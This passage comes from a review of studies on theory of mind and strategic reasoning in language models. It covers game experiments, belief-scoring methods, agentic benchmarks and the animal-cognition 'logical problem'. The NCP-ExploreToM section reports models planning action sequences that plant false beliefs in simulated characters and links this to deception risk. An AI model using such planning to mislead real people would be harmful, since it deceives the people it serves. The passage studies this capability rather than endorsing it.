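They also checked whether simulated players with the fitted settings behaved like the real ones. The reinforcement learner that best fitted DeepSeek worked in 66 per cent of simulated rounds, while DeepSeek itself worked in 1.4 per cent. The influence player fitted to GPT-5 earned about as much as GPT-5 and worked about as often, but it changed its choice in 43 per cent of rounds, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-5.

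### Rock-paper-scissors at three levels

The second game was rock-paper-scissors against algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. For the language models, the researchers renamed the moves J, Q and Z, because models favour some of the usual names. People played all three opponents. Each language-model run faced only one, and the researchers joined runs in threes to make artificial participants for the model fitting.

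GPT-5 scored higher than both people and DeepSeek at every opponent level. With each extra level, its average score rose by about 0.06 points a round, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek for a prediction before it played halved its decline but left its overall score about the same, so the large benefit seen in the inspection game did not recur.

The researchers estimated depth of reasoning with a model called CHASE. It assumes that a player assigns a probability to each level the opponent might have, updates these probabilities after every move, and reasons one level above the opponent's estimated level. By this measure, GPT-5 matched its depth to every opponent, while people did so reliably only against level-0 opponents. CHASE classified 174 of the 188 GPT-5 participants, but only 80 of 184 people, as reasoning at the depth needed against a level-2 opponent.

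There are several reasons for caution about this result. In 45 per cent of rounds, CHASE found no dominant belief about the opponent's level, and the researchers excluded those rounds. For GPT-5, a related model with fewer settings did better than CHASE after the penalty for complexity, though the two fitted its choices equally well before it. Players who chose the right depth more often, whether people or models, did not score significantly higher. We would expect a clearer relation if reasoning at the right depth wins these games.

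The comparison with people is also uneven. GPT-5 had unlimited time and a written record of the last ten rounds, while people had three seconds per move and had to rely on memory.

### Scoring the beliefs themselves

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, took a more direct approach. Their opponents are k-ToM players in two-choice hide-and-seek, so the simulator stores, at every round, the probability that the opponent will choose each side and the probability that it assigns to each of the model's choices. The researchers could therefore score three things separately:

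- the model's payoff in live play
- its forecast of what the opponent will do
- its report of what the opponent expects *it* to do.

The third is a first-order probabilistic belief with a known right answer.

In live play, each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against six opponents: a biased random player, a Q-learner, a win-stay/lose-shift player, 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so a match total can range from −50 to 50.

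Scores depended heavily on the opponent. In one of the two roles, Qwen2.5 72B averaged 48 against win-stay/lose-shift, the score that simple alternation earns if it loses only the first round. Against 2-ToM, it averaged −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider, so it won little more than a third of the rounds. The smaller 3B version lost to 2-ToM by less in both roles. Asking models to reason longer didn't reliably improve scores either.

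Asking models for a prediction first also did not consistently improve their scores. Xie and colleagues had models write down the opponent's strategy, its next move and the best reply before choosing. Against 2-ToM, this gained GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning switched off, 9.0 points a match as hider and 1.7 as seeker, though the gain as seeker is uncertain. Against win-stay/lose-shift, Qwen2.5 32B lost about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, but its runs with and without the prediction step may have differed in other ways too.

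These written steps also show the gap that Riemer and colleagues described. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B always played the move it had named as best. But it named the right reply to its own prediction in only 394 of 1,000 rounds as seeker, compared with 959 as hider. It mostly named the opposite of the move it predicted, which is the right reply only for a hider.

GPT-5.4 doesn't have this problem. In a small check of 54 decisions, it always chose the right reply to its own forecast, but it has difficulty forecasting its opponent's move.

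### GPT-5.4 with and without the opponent's belief

For the forecasts and belief reports, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, now set to medium reasoning, recorded ten-round matches so that its answers couldn't affect later play. When they supplied the opponent's exact update rules, its forecast was within 0.001 of the correct probability on 52 of 54 decisions, so it can evidently do the mathematics.

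GPT-5.4 did much worse without the rules and without knowing what kind of opponent it faced. Over 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 0.5. Having to report the belief did not reliably improve its forecast of the opponent's move. A predictor trained on other matches of the same game forecast the opponent's moves with about a third of GPT-5.4's error, so the histories did contain useful information.

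A constant guess of 0.5 is hard to beat here because the opponents' beliefs seldom stray far from that value. Suppose the opponent is 55 per cent confident that the model will choose left. If the model reports 0.9, its squared error is 0.1225, whereas the constant guess has a squared error of 0.0025. The model scores worse because it is overconfident, even though only its report correctly indicates that the opponent thinks left is more likely.

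Exaggeration can't be the only error, however. In another test, GPT-5.4 made the same 54 decisions twice, first using its own reports of the opponent's beliefs and then using the true beliefs from the simulator. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent) with its own reports and 52 times (96.3 per cent) with the true beliefs. If its reports had merely been too extreme, they would still have led it to the best action.

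Doing the opposite of what the opponent expects is enough to produce the jump to 96.3 per cent, without sophisticated reasoning. If a hider expects the model to look left, it will hide on the right, so the model should look right. If a seeker expects the model to hide on the left, it will look left, so the model should hide on the right. The content of the belief did matter, since beliefs taken from other matches led to much worse choices. But once GPT-5.4 has the correct belief, it has little left to infer. The test covered only six matches, so the percentages are rough.

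### What fine-tuning changed

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B in several ways, first to produce the best action given the history. Against 2-ToM, the model had lost by an average of 13.5 points as seeker before this training, and afterwards it won by 2.3. As hider it still lost, but by only 1.2 points instead of 14.4. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model earned +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

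A second version, which also learned to write out the intermediate steps, played better too. But on six test matches, its reports of the opponent's belief and its forecasts were both still worse than a constant guess.

Training directly on the opponent's true action probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. The forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant guess. On a new set of matches, the error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it.

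The researchers then continued the training with the description missing from half of the examples. This cut the error on undescribed opponents by 32 per cent compared with a model that always had the description in training. Forecasts improved for 1-ToM and 2-ToM opponents but got worse for 0-ToM, and it isn't clear that the 2-ToM forecasts were better than a constant forecast.

Perhaps the oddest result came from a version trained with reinforcement learning, which was rewarded partly for accurate forecasts and partly for consistency between its prediction, its stated best reply and its move. These three steps came to agree more than 99 per cent of the time, but the forecasts were worse than a constant guess and tended to point the wrong way.

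### Can both studies be right?

Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 adapts its depth of reasoning better than people do. Xie and colleagues found that its successor, GPT-5.4, can't reliably work out what an opponent believes. These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

Sohail and colleagues estimated depth from choices, but a player whose choices fit a deep model may still have inaccurate beliefs. For example, when Gemini played with the prediction step, its choices best fit a model in which the player has beliefs about what the employer expects, yet most of Gemini's predictions of the employer were wrong.

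A player's choices can also suggest deeper reasoning than it used. Suppose a level-2 opponent has mostly played Rock. It assumes that the tested player expects Rock and will answer with Paper, so it plays Scissors. The right reply is Rock. A player who works this out by recursion is reasoning at level 3, but a player who has only noticed that copying the opponent's usual move works would make the same choice.

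Xie and colleagues scored the models' beliefs against the numbers in the simulator, which is a harder test. A model might play well using information it can't express as a probability. DeepSeek-R1 distilled, whose play was better than its predictions, may be an example.

The conditions differed as well. GPT-5 played 40 rounds against each opponent and chose its own moves, so it could test how the opponent reacted. In the belief tests, GPT-5.4 read ten rounds of someone else's match. That may have been too little information, although the same histories were enough for the trained predictor. Asking GPT-5 for its beliefs during the rock-paper-scissors games would give a fairer comparison.

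For now, the choices are good evidence that GPT-5 adapts to its opponent, but weaker evidence about how it does so. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 family, so they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would play.

### Telling the model its opponent's level

A tester can also tell the model how deeply its opponent reasons instead of having the model learn it. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* with opponents from level 0 to level 9, so correct play required one to ten steps of reasoning.

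Zhang and Sarkar first had to find games in which every level leads to a different move. Rock-paper-scissors is unsuitable because best replies return to the starting move after three steps, so a level-3 player makes the same move as a level-0 player. In one of their games, both players pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that number, plus a bonus of 24 for being exactly two below the other player or 8 for being one below. A level-0 player picks 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

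A model could get these answers by repeatedly subtracting two, without reasoning about the other players. Zhang and Sarkar therefore added a five-player ring game in which the correct answers are 20, 17, 14 and 11, then jump to 18.

In the other condition, the model wasn't told the opponent's level but could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table shows the percentage of answers at exactly the right level, first with the level stated and then with only the past moves.

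| Model | Number game | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models were usually right, even in the ring game, where extrapolation fails. Beyond level 4, Sonnet tended to play exactly one level too low. In its written reasoning, it computed each reply correctly but stopped one step early.

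The mistake starts at level 4, where the wording of the prompt changes. For opponents at levels 0 to 3, the prompt describes the opponent's thinking in ordinary language, and the model has to count the levels itself. From level 4 upwards, the prompt names the level. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of depth. Perhaps Sonnet misread the task and took "Level 6" as the level to play, when the right reply to a level-6 opponent is level 7. In that case, the mistake would not show a limit on how deeply it can reason.

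The low scores with past moves need a different explanation. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's level from its play. But they based their answer key on the assumption that the opponent always makes its most likely move, and the past moves they generated vary.

In the demand game, both players claim part of a prize of 20. If the claims add up to more than 20, the lower claimant gets 80 per cent of their claim and the other player gets nothing. Under the sampling rule behind the table, a level-1 opponent claims 19 only about 41 per cent of the time, and usually claims slightly less the rest of the time. The answer key counts 18 as the correct claim, which would earn 5.9 on average against this opponent. Claiming 15 would earn 10.5, so a model that studied the history and chose a more profitable claim would be marked wrong.

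In the all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids and the higher one wins 12, the same calculation puts the best bid against a level-1 opponent one above the answer key. The models were within one level of the key 78 to 90 per cent of the time. They did well in the number game, where the large bonus keeps nearly all of the opponent's moves at one value. So these scores seem to depend more on how much the opponent's past moves varied than on whether the models could interpret them.

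### Players that keep to one level

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models don't adapt their depth of reasoning at all. In this account, a model recognises the type of game, retrieves a level of play associated with it, and keeps playing at that level.

Teo tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B in a public goods game, in which four players repeatedly decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. People typically start at around half and then cut back, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The 32B model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts. But its contributions did not consistently drop in a final round that the prompt had announced, when there was nothing left to gain from cooperating.

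In the guessing game where the winner is closest to two-thirds of the average, the 32B model answered 44.44 at every temperature setting. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model appears to have taken two steps of reasoning from the top of the scale instead of from the usual starting point of 50.

The evidence for a fixed level is weaker than the title suggests, because the other players were copies of the same model rather than confederates. If everyone keeps contributing, no player sees evidence that would justify cutting back. When Teo instead told the 32B model what the others contributed on average, it gave 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, about the same as people who cooperate when others do. Adding a few confederates programmed to contribute less each round would show whether the model also contributes less.

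## Can agents act on what others believe in a shared environment?

A hide-and-seek player can only choose left or right, but an agent in a simulated house or office can also carry things around, send people out of the room and pass on news. It can therefore change what others believe as well as respond to it. Two studies from 2026 tested language models in such environments. In one, GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of its tasks. In the other, seven models, including the newer GPT-5.4, averaged about 5 per cent on the harder half of its tasks.

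### Giving Olivia a false belief

The first test is NCP-ExploreToM, in which the characters go wherever the tested model sends them. Slater and colleagues gave the model six actions:

- send a character, or itself, into a room
- take a character, or itself, out of a room
- put an object into a container
- take an object out of a container
- move an object to another room
- change a property of an object, such as the charge of a laptop.

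Characters see everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing that happens elsewhere. They know what is in a container only if they saw it go in, and they never guess.

One goal, from the instructions for the human participants, is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is really in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. Three steps are enough:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
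2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

The order matters. If the laptop leaves before Olivia does, she sees it go and the false belief never forms.

Slater and colleagues built all the goals from 24 basic ones, six for each of four kinds of fact: which room an object is in, which room a person is in, which container an object is in, and what value a property has. The six are a true belief, a false belief and four second-order combinations, in which someone has a true or false belief about another person's true or false belief. For example, Liam might think Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room when she knows it is in reception. To arrange this, the model can show them both the laptop in the break room, send Liam away, and then move the laptop and Olivia to reception.

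The test used the 24 basic goals, 64 pairs and 32 triples, each in five settings, for a total of 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one belief has to be false. The six models were from 2024 and 2025, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed. The last column is for the question-and-answer version, in which the model reads a story whose events achieve the goal.

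| | True-belief goals, acting | False-belief goals, acting | False-belief goals, answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

GPT-5 beat people only on the false-belief goals. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than people on these, but the difference was not statistically significant.

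Slater and colleagues argue that even true-belief goals require theory of mind, because the model must make sure the characters witness the right events. The Haiku models' scores make this doubtful. Claude 3 Haiku achieved 88 per cent of the true-belief goals but only one of the 440 false-belief goals. A model can achieve many true-belief goals just by putting people and objects in the places specified in the goal, since the characters then see the truth.

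Every model did better with true beliefs than with false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider a good sign for safety because deception often depends on false beliefs. But they point out that the gap was much smaller, at 8 percentage points, for GPT-5, the most capable model. The models were given goals but no reason to want anyone deceived, so the scores don't show when a model would choose to deceive.

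More complex goals were harder. For Sonnet 4.5, each extra basic goal in a false-belief task cut the odds of success by more than half. The order of the beliefs mattered less. People and the newer models did about as well on second-order parts as on first-order ones, perhaps because second-order goals often need little extra planning. In the example with Liam, the model mainly has to keep him from seeing the laptop move, which it would also have to do if the goal were only to mislead him about the laptop.

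### Completing a task but failing its questions

Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered questions about more than 80 per cent of the false-belief tasks, but completed fewer than half of the tasks when they had to act. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. Each task has a matching set of questions, so we can also check whether a model that fails the questions tends to fail the task.

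| Model | Tasks completed when it answered every question correctly | Tasks completed when it got a question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 of 338 (82%) | 74 of 102 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 of 355 (52%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 of 356 (38%) | 26 of 84 (31%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 of 370 (36%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

GPT-5 completed 74 of the tasks whose questions about beliefs it had failed, or nearly three-quarters of them. A model therefore doesn't have to be able to answer questions about a belief before it can bring that belief about.

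Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may do better on tasks in an agentic format because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. A simpler possibility is that acting is easier because the model chooses its own sequence of events, whereas the questions are about a story that a program generated. When acting, the model can take the shortest route, as in the three steps with Olivia's laptop, and only has to keep track of its own moves. Some of the mismatches are probably random too, because GPT-5 attempted each version only once and its answers can vary from run to run.

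GPT-5 also took 240 tasks with four or five basic goals each. On these it scored 69 per cent at answering and 58 per cent at acting, so its equal scores on the main test may not hold for longer plans.

### A house where nobody knows everything

In EnactToM, two to four agents share a simulated house and have to arrange it in a certain way. Juneja and colleagues give each agent private facts, or "secrets", such as which cabinet an object belongs on. In all 300 tasks, some rooms are closed to some agents and each agent can send only a limited number of messages. In 172 of them, agents can message only certain teammates. Some houses also have complications such as a switch that controls something in another room.

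In half of the tasks, the agents share one goal. In the other half, they have private goals as well.

In one failed task, for example, a picture frame belongs on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows this but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is in the closet but can't go in there. Agent 2 knows neither fact, and each agent can send one message. Agent 0 should immediately tell a teammate about the cabinet.

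Agent 0 spent 15 turns on other jobs and didn't mention cabinet 43 until turn 16, when the run was nearly over. On turn 5, agent 1 had guessed cabinet 40 and told agent 2 to put the frame there, which agent 2 did. The two then used up their messages confirming that everything was finished.

Nobody told agent 0 that its teammates lacked this fact or that it should share it. The rules for writing secrets forbid advice on how to coordinate. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed this rule so that a secret could include an instruction to tell a particular teammate something, the average success rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent.

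A language-model agent writes the tasks. To check each task, a program counts the nested "knows that" operators in the goal, two other language models judge the task's quality, and the agents must complete it in a baseline run with all the secrets revealed.

Juneja and colleagues also checked by hand whether the stated depth of 50 tasks was right. In 49 of them, the agent whose knowledge mattered could not see the fact directly. In 33 of those 49, the information had to pass through a third agent.

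However, since only the physical part of the goal counts towards success, a team might complete a depth-3 task without reasoning at that depth. The models also often failed at depth 1, where an agent only has to learn a fact. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how many levels of belief a model can handle.

### Why the hard scores are so low

The table gives the average percentages of successful runs and of correct answers to questions about what teammates knew, on the standard and hard splits.

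| Model | Standard, acting | Standard, answering | Hard, acting | Hard, answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Mean | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

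Juneja and colleagues emphasise that all seven models had a Pass^3 of 0.0 per cent on the hard tasks, meaning that none completed any task in all three runs, while they answered 45.0 per cent of the belief questions correctly. The first figure requires three successes in a row, whereas the second is an average. When the same measure is used for both, the models averaged 5.2 per cent on the tasks and 45.0 per cent on the belief questions, and their Pass^3 scores were 0.0 and 16.4 per cent. The gap is large on either measure, but the zero adds little, since an agent that succeeds in one run out of twenty will hardly ever succeed three times in a row.

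On the standard tasks, there was no gap on average. Five of the seven models acted at least as well as they answered.

The difference between the splits comes from how the researchers made the tasks. They showed the task-writing agent examples from an existing pool. GPT-5.4, Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80 per cent of the examples shown for the standard split and 90 per cent of those shown for the hard one. The pipeline accepted a new task only if the target model failed it under normal conditions and completed it in the baseline run.

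This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, and it keeps a benchmark useful as models improve. But it lowers the acting scores by design, and it doesn't select for difficult belief questions. The models answered more than twice as many questions correctly on the hard split as on the standard one, which the paper doesn't explain. So we can't use the 40-point gap to estimate how much worse models generally are at acting than at answering.

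The acceptance rule also limits what we can learn from the baseline run. It requires a success in one condition and a failure in the other, so the target model's scores with and without the secrets revealed would differ even if its results varied at random. The difference alone therefore can't be attributed to theory of mind.

*EmToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reported results for ten models on an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the models answered better than they acted on both splits. Gemini-Pro completed 18.7 per cent of the standard tasks in that version and 39.2 per cent in the later one, so the scores depend a good deal on which tasks are used. The results for Claude Haiku and Claude Opus are identical in all four columns, which looks like a copying error.

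### What went wrong in 40 failures

Juneja and colleagues read the records of 40 failed runs and classified 37 of them as breakdowns in tracking or sharing knowledge. In seven runs, an agent kept a crucial fact to itself until a teammate had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent acted without making sure that the teammate who needed to know was told. In four, agents wasted scarce messages. The other breakdowns involved private goals or requests that a teammate couldn't carry out, and the paper doesn't give separate counts for these.

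Some of these failures have little to do with beliefs. In one run, an agent tried to message a teammate it couldn't reach. The simulator returned a message naming the teammate it could reach, but the agent later tried the unreachable one again. It had ignored a rule of the game, and could have avoided the mistake without attributing a belief to anyone.

In another run, an agent opened a fridge and told nobody. The fridge was supposed to be open, so under the benchmark's rule, the agent's silence could have caused the failure only if someone needed to know the fridge was open to do something else.

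The runs with private goals are even harder to interpret. In one, the shared goal was to have the fridge open, but two agents had private instructions to leave it closed. Both told their teammates about the conflict straight away. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure to foresee that others could then block the private goals, but a person in the same position might well consider it honest and sensible.

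### One agent or a whole team?

Copies of the tested model appear to play all the roles in EnactToM. The paper doesn't state outright who controls the partners, but it reports results under a single model's name and describes the failures as that model's failures to coordinate, and every agent in the team is asked the final questions.

If agents can act on what others believe in a shared environment, the score belongs to the whole team. If three agents each have to do their part, and each independently does it correctly 80 per cent of the time, the team succeeds in 51 per cent of runs. A 5 per cent team success rate would fit three agents that each do their part correctly 37 per cent of the time. In the picture-frame task, agent 2 did exactly what its teammate asked, but the team's failure still counted against it.

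In NCP-ExploreToM, the other characters can't make mistakes. If a character such as Olivia ends up with the wrong belief, the tested model put her in the wrong place or moved things in the wrong order. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the model never has to deal with characters who have their own plans.

A tester could combine the two designs by giving one tested model scripted partners. In the picture-frame task, agents 1 and 2 could be programmed to follow instructions and to guess when they lack information. Any failure to mention cabinet 43 in time would then be the tested model's error.

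### Why the two tests seem to disagree

| | NCP-ExploreToM | EnactToM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the agent have to achieve? | Beliefs named in the goal | A physical arrangement, for which it must work out who needs to know what |
| What does it know? | Everything that happens, because it causes it all | Its own secrets, what it sees and what others tell it |
| What do the others do? | Obey and watch | Act on their own information, sometimes with private goals |
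| How do beliefs change? | The agent chooses who sees what | Partly through a few messages |
| How did the researchers choose the tasks? | By combining basic goals | By keeping tasks that a model had failed |

These differences are large enough that both results could be correct. NCP-ExploreToM specifies whose belief the model should change and what that belief should become, much as a second-order question specifies how many levels deep to reason. The model then has to find a sequence of moves. In EnactToM, agent 0 has to realise unprompted that its teammates don't know about cabinet 43, and that this matters more than the job it is doing. Performance improved when secrets could include coordination advice, which suggests that this step accounts for some of the failures.

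The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference on the hard split. The same seven models averaged 18.7 per cent on the standard tasks, and even those had gone through the filter for failures. The contribution of the active partners and limited messages is less clear, because the researchers did not vary them separately.

The two tests also used different models. GPT-5 was not tested on EnactToM, and GPT-5.4 was not tested on NCP-ExploreToM. Giving both tests to one model, with scripted partners in the second, would show much more than comparing the published scores.

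### Choosing the same word without talking

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested coordination without messages. Two copies of a model each take on a profession and try to pick the same word from a list of four. They need a *Schelling point*, an option that each player chooses because it expects the other to choose it too.

Suppose one player is a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The researchers vary which players know the other's profession, and both players know who has been told.

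| Who knows the other's profession? | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | stitches | It fits both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't know that the tailor would favour "fabric" or "stitches" |
| Neither | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Each player sees the words in random order, so the players can't coordinate by picking the first word. The test combined ten pairs of professions, three states of knowledge and three kinds of prompt, which made 90 games for each of 14 models.

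Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices in nearly all games where at least one player knew the other's profession. Most other models made them in fewer than half of the games where both players knew, and in about 20 to 30 per cent of those where only one knew. When neither knew, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games if prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, and hardly ever without that prompt. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble without it.

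When only the tailor knows, the surgeon can choose correctly by picking the most surgical word. The tailor has the harder task of ignoring its own profession, and Rocca and colleagues found that most failures came from the player in the tailor's position. So although this score also measures the pair together, the design shows fairly clearly which player went wrong.

In some failures, both players had correctly described who knew what, which is further evidence that a model can track a belief without using it.

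These results are preliminary. Each combination of model, prompt and state of knowledge was tested in only ten games, so a success rate of 30 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 11 to 60 per cent. No people took the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, so it may have had an advantage in recognising which word was meant to suit both players.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself can also make coordination easier, because both players have the same associations. They may both choose "scalpel" out of habit, without considering what the other knows. Rocca and colleagues therefore count only the expected word as a success, even though any match wins the game. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* also concludes that high scores in such self-play can hide poor coordination.

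### How well do newer models answer questions?

Some recent question-answering tests also use shared environments. *ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) uses text and images of scenes in which up to four agents move around and communicate. Some agents cooperate while others obstruct, and the tested model has to track several agents' mental states at once. Bortoletto and colleagues found that models at the time did poorly, especially on these new kinds of task.

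*SoMi-ToM* (2025) has 1,225 multiple-choice questions about images and videos of social interactions. Models scored 40.1 percentage points below people on events shown from a participant's point of view, and 26.4 points below on events shown from outside.

Newer models have improved greatly on conversation-based tests. FANToM, which Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2023, uses small talk among several people. One person leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person who left may return later. The model then answers several kinds of question about the same piece of information: what a particular person believes, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. To pass the strictest measure, the model must answer all of them correctly.

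GPT-4 passed 12.3 per cent of these sets in 2023. A re-run in 2026 covered 174 of the original 870 sets, chosen to keep the same mix of questions. GPT-5.5 passed 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed more than 60 per cent. Graduate students passed 87.5 per cent in the original study. The re-run used a language model to mark the answers, while the original used simpler text matching, so the change in marking may account for a little of the improvement. The re-run didn't include GPT-6 or other models from the second half of 2026, which may well do better.

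The models did better when they had to choose between two statements about one person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People did about equally well on both. In one conversation, Josue talked about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrived, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel knew about it. In another, GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and left out someone who had been there for the relevant remark.

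Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina comes in later and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he believes she does, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That reading is reasonable, but under the strict measure the model fails the whole set because of it.

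## Could an agent pass without modelling anyone's beliefs?

A tested agent can observe only evidence of Sally's belief, such as whether she was in the room when Anne moved the marble, and not the belief itself. An agent that responded directly to this evidence, without attributing any belief to her, might still give the correct answer every time.

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raised this objection to research on chimpanzees. They accepted that a chimpanzee probably forms general categories of behaviour, such as a threat display, and predicts what usually follows, but they thought such categories might be all it needs to pass the tests.

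### The objection, premise by premise

Penn and Povinelli developed the argument in 2007, and philosophers now call it the "logical problem". Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, reconstructs it. Applied to the marble, it goes like this:

1. An agent can attribute a belief to Sally only on the basis of something observable, such as her absence when the marble moved.
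2. The belief helps the agent predict what Sally will do only if it knows how people with that belief behave.
3. An agent that knows both of these things can skip the belief and use a rule: someone who was absent when a thing moved will look in the old place.
4. The rule and the attributed belief give the same prediction.
5. A correct prediction therefore doesn't show that the agent attributed a belief.

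In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner describes the philosopher Robert Lurz's general method for constructing such explanations. The method takes any explanation in which an animal attributes a mental state and replaces that mental state with the observable grounds for attributing it. Scrub-jays, for example, tend to move their hidden food if a competitor watched them hide it. Michelson and colleagues note that a jay could do this by registering that the competitor's head was pointing at the hiding place, without thinking that the competitor knows where the food is.

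Halina objects to the recipe because it works on any single experiment. Nobody is telepathic, so we could redescribe any successful mind reader, including an adult human, as someone who follows rules about observable cues. The philosopher Carl Hempel had noticed the same thing about scientific theories in general. If a theory uses something unobservable to connect two observations, a law could connect the observations directly. Buckner gives the example of cows, which we recognise by how they look, sound and smell. Few people would conclude from this that we have concepts only of those cues and not of cows.

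So no single test can answer the objection. The dispute is over whether a set of tests can.

### Rules for competitive feeding

Povinelli and Vonk applied their argument to the experiments in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for hidden food. A subordinate could do well by avoiding food that the dominant was facing. In a control condition, a different dominant, who had not watched the hiding, came out to compete. The subordinate could still do well by registering which dominant had been facing the food.

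But different conditions require different rules. The table compares three rules in three situations. In the first, the competitor sees where the food goes. In the second, it sees the food placed but misses a later move. The third is the trial from Standoff in which the opponent sees a small treat go into box B, but misses a large one going into box A and then misses the swap. The opponent will go to B, so the agent should take the small treat, which is now in A.

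| Rule | Informed competitor | Missed move | Missed swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid any food the competitor has ever faced | Leaves the food (right) | Leaves the food (wrong) | Goes to B (wrong) |
| Avoid food the competitor was facing when it reached its present place | Leaves the food (right) | Takes the food (right) | Goes to B (wrong) |
| Avoid the last place where the competitor was facing food | Leaves the food (right) | Takes the food (right) | Goes to A (right) |

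The first rule is sometimes called the "evil eye", as if the dominant's gaze spoiled the food. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* discusses a game that Juliane Kaminski and colleagues used to test it. Two chimpanzees took turns choosing between buckets. Two of the buckets held food, but the competitor had seen only one of them being baited. Subjects were more likely to avoid that bucket when the competitor had chosen first. Under the evil-eye rule, the order of turns should make no difference.

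The third rule is right every time, but to follow it, an agent has to keep a record of where each competitor last saw food, and leave that record unchanged when the food moves without the competitor seeing. Standoff's puppets store the same information in their own memories. In this game, it is hard to say what attributing a belief would add to such a record.

An agent may also succeed because of its own preferences. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees competed for two food sticks of equal length, one of which looked longer from the competitor's side. They avoided that stick more often when the competitor had already chosen, as if they had worked out which one it would take. But chimpanzees tested alone found the same stick more attractive, so those in the competition may have assumed that the competitor would want what they wanted. When the researchers changed the set-up to remove this preference,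 the competitor did not affect the chimpanzees' choices. Six-year-old children passed. A tester can likewise check an artificial agent by repeating every trial without the confederate.

### Many different cues

Halina's main reply is that researchers should vary the cues while keeping the mental state the same. Chimpanzees treat a competitor as unable to see food when the competitor faces away, has its eyes closed or has its view blocked by an opaque barrier. These situations look quite different, but in all of them the competitor can't see the food.

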